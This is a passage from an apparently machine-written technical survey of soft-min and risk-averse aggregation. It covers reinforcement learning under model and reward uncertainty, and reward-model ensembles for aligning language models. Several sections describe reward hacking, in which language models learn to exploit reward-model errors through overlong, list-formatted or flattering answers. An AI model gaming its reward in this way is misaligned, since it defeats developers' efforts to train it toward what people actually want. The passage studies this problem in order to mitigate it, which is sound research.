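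They tested a faster version of the algorithm on an inventory problem and on a cart balancing a pole. On the inventory problem, which involves both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, the soft-robust method had a slightly higher mean return and a smaller variance than a method averse only to aleatoric risk. The cart's dynamics were deterministic, so the only uncertainty was about the model. There, the method averse only to aleatoric risk had as much variance as a risk-neutral one, while the soft-robust method cut the variance by more than half with a mean return close to the risk-neutral one. These results support separating epistemic from aleatoric risk but are weaker evidence for the whole-policy soft-min. The faster version puts a one-step prediction error inside the exponential, whereas the constraint uses the expected return of the whole policy.

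### RASR

Hau and colleagues apply one risk measure to both model uncertainty and the randomness of outcomes, in a framework they call RASR, for risk-averse soft-robust. They assume that a new transition model is drawn independently at every step. The probability of each next state is then its average over the models, so the problem is equivalent to risk-averse planning in one average model. This treats model uncertainty as additional randomness, so errors about the model do not persist from step to step. They chose this assumption because it makes optimisation easier, and left models that stay fixed to future work. If the reward function were redrawn in the same way, their method would assess reward uncertainty separately at each step and miss the risk of repeating the same mistake.

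Their dynamic program also deals with discounting. A return that begins t steps in the future counts only γ^t as much, so the planner uses a risk aversion of α γ^t at step t:

v_t(s) = max over a of S_{αγ^t}[ r(s, a) + γ v_{t+1}(s′) ],

where the soft-min is over the random next state s′. The best policy is deterministic but depends on time. It needs no randomisation because the joint criterion ranks policies by the average of exp(−α × return) over runs, and for a mixture of two policies this average lies between theirs.

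Because α γ^t shrinks toward zero, the agent becomes almost risk-neutral far in the future. For an endless task, the planner can therefore use the cautious recursion for T steps and then switch to the best risk-neutral policy. The loss from switching is at most (α/8)·(Δ/(1 − γ))²·γ^(2T), where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. With α = 0.01, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, about 240 cautious steps keep the loss below 0.1.

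For EVaR, Hau and colleagues solve this problem for a grid of values of α and keep the policy with the highest EVaR. The best score as a function of α may have several peaks, so a search that assumes a single peak could miss the highest one. When the range of possible returns is Δ/(1 − γ) = 100 and the tail is the worst 1%, their bound requires about 76 values of α to come within 1 of the best EVaR.

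With whole-policy values over reward hypotheses, no grid is necessary. Written in terms of the temperature τ = 1/α, the EVaR objective is

−τ log Σ p_i exp(−v_i/τ) − τ log(1/δ),

which is concave in τ and the v_i jointly. A solver can therefore find the best temperature and the best occupancies at the same time.

Hau and colleagues compared their EVaR policies with several alternatives on three standard problems. The table gives the EVaR of the return over the worst 1%, where higher is better.

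| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR with EVaR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Entropic recursion with constant α | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| CVaR over models only | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| CVaR over chance only | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| Risk-neutral | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

In river-swim, a small uncertainty about the model has a large effect on the return, and the risk-neutral method does badly. In the population problem, the uncertainty is large but has little effect, and methods that are cautious only about the model do worse than the risk-neutral one. Changing α over time matters most in this problem, where holding it constant lowers the score by almost 1,300.

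RASR had an advantage in this comparison because the table reports the quantity it optimises, and because the simulated models changed at every step, as it assumes. Several competitors optimise other objectives, such as CVaR over models. Hau and colleagues report that RASR also led when they scored policies by CVaR or value at risk, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. But none of the three problems tests the case where a single mistaken reward function applies for a whole run.

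### Which risk measures permit dynamic programming

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) settle a general version of the question for uncertain transitions and known rewards. Their agent takes the expected return under each transition model and applies a risk measure across the models, as the whole-policy soft-min does across reward functions. They ask when the resulting values satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses each state's value in terms of the values of the states that follow it.

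Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never fall when every return rises, only the worst case and the best case satisfy the equation in general if the model stays fixed during a run. If the model is redrawn at every step, the mean also satisfies it.

The soft-min fails because it doesn't scale with the returns. A transition to a later state multiplies that state's value by a probability and a discount factor, so the risk measure must scale in the same way. Transitions to two different states add their values, so the measure must also be additive for independent uncertainties, which rules out CVaR. Additivity leaves only mixtures of soft-mins at different levels of α, including negative levels, which are risk-seeking. The scaling requirement then eliminates every level except zero and the two infinities.

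Even for the mean, the Bellman equation can give the wrong value when the model is fixed but unknown. In the paper's example, an agent earns 1 per step, including the step on which it leaves, and stays each time with an unknown probability X, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, its expected return is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. The Bellman equation gives 1.347 because it uses the original distribution of X at every step, even though staying for several steps is evidence that X is high.

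These results do not apply unchanged to rewards. With known transitions, the mean always permits dynamic programming, because the planner can use the averaged reward function. The worst case permits it in Benyamine and colleagues' setting only because they assume that uncertainty is independent across states. Reward hypotheses usually link states, since a function that penalises lava does so wherever lava appears. In the coin example, a maximin agent plans to take (0, 3), because the minimum is 1.5 under that plan and 0.5 under the alternative. But on tails it prefers (1, 1), whose minimum is 1, to (0, 3), whose minimum is 0. The hard minimum is therefore as inconsistent as the soft-min when the hypotheses form an arbitrary list.

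A problem can still be tractable when dynamic programming fails. Benyamine and colleagues suggest enlarging the state, using recursive risk measures or following gradients of the objective. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* uses gradients because Bellman equations require the risk measure to be interchangeable with the choice of later actions. Its theory covers only coherent risk measures applied across models, which include CVaR and EVaR but not the soft-min.

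When transitions are fixed but uncertain, even maximising the mean is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Benyamine and colleagues list the complexity of finding the best entropic policy in this setting as unknown. Uncertain rewards are easier because a policy has the same occupancies under every reward hypothesis. With finitely many states and known transitions, the concave program finds the best soft-min policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

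## Soft-min aggregation of reward models for language models

Developers of language models also have to choose among several reward functions that fit the evidence about equally well. A language model can write too many responses for a planner to optimise over occupancies, so developers use the reward functions to train the model or select among its outputs. Most experiments combine the reward functions with an average, a minimum or a variance penalty, and few use the soft-min.

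A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Developers train it on pairs of responses for which people have marked the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y_1 to y_2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)))),

and developers fit the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

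At first this improves the responses. Later the score keeps rising but quality, as people would judge it, falls, because the language model has learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as decision-making under a misspecified model, and lists repetitive and overly long answers as typical results.

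RLHF limits the problem with a penalty on how far the language model π moves from its starting point π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL coefficient β is in units of reward, and a small β lets the model move far. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

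An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same purpose, often on the same data with different random seeds. Its K members act as equally likely reward hypotheses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

They needed a known true reward, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labels. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They then optimised a language model with two methods, best-of-n sampling and PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score, and they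 used n up to 12,500. PPO is the training algorithm that Javed and colleagues used.

With best-of-n, all three rules raised the true score by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, and a small KL coefficient of 0.01 removed the rest. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the true score.

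Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times when PPO maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This supports the usual explanation that a model trained on the mean comes to favour responses that a few members overrate.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five pretrained networks with five fine-tuning seeds each. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models from different pretrained networks disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, for both summaries and assistant dialogues.

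Ensembles whose members came from different pretrained networks worked best. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, a separate judge model preferred the summary these ensembles selected to one from the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained network and 85.3% for a single reward model. The aggregation rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on the summarisation task.

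Training still exploited errors that all the members shared. The share of assistant answers in list format rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about half. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and included fewer numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model into regions far from the preference data, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

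The soft-min cannot correct this. If all five members overrate a response, so does their soft-min at every α.

Arbitrary offsets are a problem here too, because each member can add its own constant for each prompt without changing its fit to the preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero. Both the minimum and the soft-min need this correction.

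### Evidence since the first ensemble experiments

A more diverse ensemble does not always prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models from different families, including the model in training, gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. An average of log-probabilities is the log of their geometric mean, so one confident rejection already lowered the reward sharply. A soft-min at α = 1 would have used the stricter harmonic mean, but it would not have helped where all four models approved of a wrong solution.

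Theory supports ensembles with the same reservation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on average under the starting model, and derives how quickly an ensemble average reaches that closeness. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members but not errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that the risk from shared errors can't be estimated from the ensemble alone, since the members' scores can agree either because they are right or because they make the same mistake.

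Each extra ensemble member also adds training or scoring time. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several designs that need less compute, including members that share most of one network and members that differ only in small adapters. Some researchers instead average the members' parameters into one network. This network gives each response a single score, so there is no spread for a soft-min to penalise.

### A common formula and its temperature

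Hahami and colleagues show that the rules of Coste and colleagues are all special cases or approximations of the soft-min. They treat the score of each response as uncertain and ask what single number should replace r(x, y) in the KL-regularised objective. If an adversary may reweight the ensemble members at a price, the answer is

r̃(x, y) = −(1/α) log Σ p_i exp(−α r_i(x, y)).

The soft-min approaches the mean as α goes to 0 and the minimum as α goes to infinity. When the ensemble's scores are Gaussian, it equals the variance rule with λ = α/2, so the λ of 0.5 that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling corresponds to α = 1. Applying the soft-min to each response is at least as cautious as applying it to the policy's expected scores, because the adversary can reweight the ensemble members differently for each response.

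Hahami and colleagues then set the temperature 1/α equal to the KL coefficient β for simplicity, though they say the two have distinct roles and need not be equal. More generally, they allow 1/α = cβ, where c sets the desired degree of pessimism.

Tying the temperature to β has one advantage. If all scores and β become ten times as large, the temperature does too, so the trained policy stays the same. Any fixed c has this advantage, so this is not a reason to choose c = 1.

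The case against tying α to β is that β reflects how much of the original model's behaviour a developer wants to keep, while α reflects how much the developer distrusts the reward models. If a developer lowers β because the original model is poor, the tied rule becomes more cautious about the rewards, even though the reward models are no worse. A smaller β also lets the language model move further from the preference data, which could justify more caution. But if the ensemble works as intended, its members disagree more there, and the soft-min already penalises that disagreement.

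Setting c = 1 looks doubtful. At β = 0.01, the coefficient that worked well for Coste and colleagues, the tied α is 100. The soft-min of five scores is then within log(5)/100, or about 0.016, of the lowest score, so it is practically the minimum.

The variance rule, which Hahami and colleagues recommend for small ensembles, does worse. The tied λ is 50. With that λ and five members, the rule gives a value below every member's score whenever the standard deviation of the scores exceeds about 0.036. In one PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1, sometimes with β = 0.01, a combination that corresponds to c = 500. A developer who follows this proposal should therefore either tune c or use the exact soft-min.

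Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, only their illustration with ten scores. They suggest that real ensembles have fairly symmetric scores because the variance penalty has succeeded, but its success is weak evidence, since Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between aggregation rules, which also suggests that tuning α may not help much.

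They point out that the soft-min is useful only if the spread of scores reflects real uncertainty. Standard preference data record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice, which makes the reward models poorly calibrated. They recommend training on graded preferences instead, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

### Log-sum-exp over responses and over reward hypotheses

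KL-regularised training contains a log-sum-exp even when there is only one reward model. The highest value of the objective for a prompt is

β log Z(x) = β log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The sum runs over responses, and the signs are the reverse of those in the soft-min because the language model chooses the response. The formula's value therefore lies between the average score under π_ref and the best score available, and a smaller β moves it towards the best score. The formula does not account for uncertainty about the reward, and training with a small β is not cautious.

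The soft-min over reward models first gives each response a single score r̃(x, y), and the log-sum-exp over responses then uses these scores in place of r(x, y).

Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation, which leads to the opposite attitude to uncertainty. It uses a standard device that treats choosing a response as inference. Imagine an event called "optimal" that has probability exp(r/β) for a response with reward r, after a shift that makes the highest reward zero. Starting from π_ref and conditioning on this event by Bayes' rule gives the policy π* above. If r is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average of exp(r/β) over the reward hypotheses, and the effective score becomes

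β log Σ p_i exp(r_i(x, y)/β).

Since the exponential is convex, this is never below the mean, so disagreement raises a response's score. Conditioning on "optimal" favours hypotheses that rate the response highly, as if the language model could choose the true reward function as well as the response, whereas the soft-min treats the reward function as if an adversary chose it.

The optimistic formula comes from assuming that the event's probability is exponential in the reward. Bayes' rule alone does not require optimism, since the event is a modelling device that nobody observes. A Bayesian who maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean reward, because the objective is linear in r.

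A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose the language model can write only A or B, with equal probability before training, and β is 1. Two reward models both give A a score of 1, but one gives B a 3 and the other gives it a 0. Used alone, reward model i would give each response y the weight π_ref(y | x) exp(r_i(x, y)/β). All four rules amount to averaging these weights in some way and then rescaling them.

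| Rule | Effective score of B | Probability of B after training | How it combines the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.36 | 80% | Arithmetic mean |
| Mean score | 1.5 | 62% | Geometric mean |
| Soft-min with 1/α = β | 0.64 | 41% | Harmonic mean |
| Minimum | 0 | 27% | Lowest weight |

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use the last of these rules. They train several language models on separate parts of the preference data, without explicit reward models, and weight each response based on the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. Before taking the minimum, they correct for a constant that depends on the model and the prompt. The method did better than ordinary direct preference optimisation, which it extends, on language models with 7 to 34 billion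 parameters. They prove their guarantee for finite sets of prompts and responses.

Soft selection among responses can also reduce reward hacking a little, though it involves no ensemble. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot models that propose 75 candidate actions for a verifier to score. Soft selection picks a candidate at random, favoring those with higher scores, so that one overestimated score does not decide the choice. When the verifier's output was noisy, soft selection raised safe completions from 44.5% to 45.8% and lowered violations from 9.8% to 8.2%. No single degree of softness was best for both measures under every type of error.

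### DARC

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the soft-min when selecting among finished responses, so the language model needs no retraining. The model writes a fixed pool of candidates for each prompt, and each candidate has several satisfaction scores. The method picks the candidate with the highest soft-min of these scores.

When human ratings are available, the scores come from different people, so a low soft-min means that some people dislike the response. This is different from uncertainty about a single true reward. If there are no human ratings, a reward model scores several rewritten versions of the response, and the spread of those scores stands in for human disagreement.

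A second soft-min guards against errors in the reward models themselves. Zou and colleagues first shift and rescale each of three reward models' scores within every prompt, because the models use different scales. They then compute a soft-min of each model's scores for a candidate and combine the three values with the second soft-min, which has its own risk aversion. If both levels used the same risk aversion, the result would equal a single soft-min over all the rescaled scores.

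DARC has two main variants. DARC-τ excludes candidates whose soft-min falls too far below their mean. DARC-ε picks the candidate with the smallest spread among those whose soft-min is within ε of the best.

In the human evaluation, one group of raters supplied the scores for selection and another judged the results. The questions came from MT-Bench, a standard set of conversation prompts. The comparison included several other selection methods, including RBoN, which adds a regularisation term to best-of-n, and DeAL, which uses a reward to guide the search during generation.

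| Method | Mean rating | Spread between raters | Average over worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| RBoN | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.26 |
| DeAL | 7.83 | 0.72 | 7.08 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

DARC-ε gained the most over selection by the mean on prompts where people disagreed most. In the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, it gained 0.125 points, and 80 of 100 comparisons were ties. In the fifth with the most disagreement, it gained 1.04 points, with 51 wins and 4 losses.

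DARC probably achieves a higher mean rating than a rule that maximises the mean partly because it handles noisy ratings better. A few ratings give only a rough estimate of a response's true average, and a response with widely varying ratings is more likely to have a high average by luck. Zou and colleagues make a related argument for penalising spread. If the true averages were known, no rule could achieve a higher mean than the one that maximises it, so this part of the benefit would shrink with more raters per response.

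The automated results are less convincing. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MT-Bench, DARC lowered the spread of scores across rewritten versions from 6.50 to 5.41, but it also lowered the mean score slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46. A competing method that penalises unusual responses reached a spread of 5.43. DARC selects responses partly by their spread, so Zou and colleagues treat a related trade-off score only as supporting evidence. On the most contested prompts in the human evaluation, the trade-off scores printed for DARC and DARC-ε are 0.3 higher than the other columns imply, though both would still beat the competing selection methods after correction.

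Rewriting a response is only a partial substitute for asking several people. The two measures of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.65, which fell to 0.41 after controlling for mean score and length. A rewrite that preserves style may also preserve features that the reward model wrongly rewards, such as excessive length. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried rewrites that remove long-windedness, special formatting and flattery.

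The version with three reward models is closest to the usual soft-min treatment of reward uncertainty. Over 500 prompts, plain DARC won 278 comparisons with selection by the mean, tied 173 and lost 49. But the same three reward models both selected and judged the responses, so the comparison would not reveal errors they share. The main experiments also do not test replacing only the second soft-min with a plain average or a minimum. No published experiment seems to compare the soft-min, average and minimum on the same ensemble of reward models and judge the results by an independent measure.

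### Several goals instead of several guesses

Developers also use smoothed minimums when a language model should satisfy several goals, such as being helpful and harmless. A low score then means the language model failed at one goal, whereas a low score from one reward model in an ensemble may be a mistake. More data could show which reward model is right, but would not remove a conflict between goals.

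Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, combine small add-on networks, each specialised for one goal or a mixture of goals. They train a router to choose among them using the Tchebycheff rule, which raises the lowest weighted score relative to a reference point. Training gives more weight to goals that lag behind, and smooths these weights for stability. Across 14 goals, the method achieved better trade-offs than the 15 methods they compared it with, but the design has many other parts, so the improvement can't be credited to the smoothing.

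Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, test the smooth Tchebycheff rule more directly, alongside eight other ways of combining goals. They trained small language models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. With the smooth rule, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers became shorter and clearer but less accurate, as they did with a weighted sum. On Qwen3-1.7B, the smooth rule improved accuracy, brevity and clarity, while the weighted sum still made one of them worse as it improved the others.

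Their explanation is that a small training step improves a goal only if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that goal. Easy goals such as brevity can dominate the combined score, and accuracy then falls if shorter responses are more often wrong. The same reasoning applies to an ensemble, where a step that raises the average soft-min score can lower the average score under one of the reward models.

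A comparison outside language models suggests that smoothness may matter little. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) steers generative models towards designs that satisfy several objectives, which it combines using a weighted sum, two versions of the hard Tchebycheff rule or a soft-min version. The soft-min temperature is set to 10% of the range of the objectives in the existing data, without tuning. Steering improved the chosen objective under all four rules, although the paper's guarantee requires a smooth rule. The same method ranked first under each.
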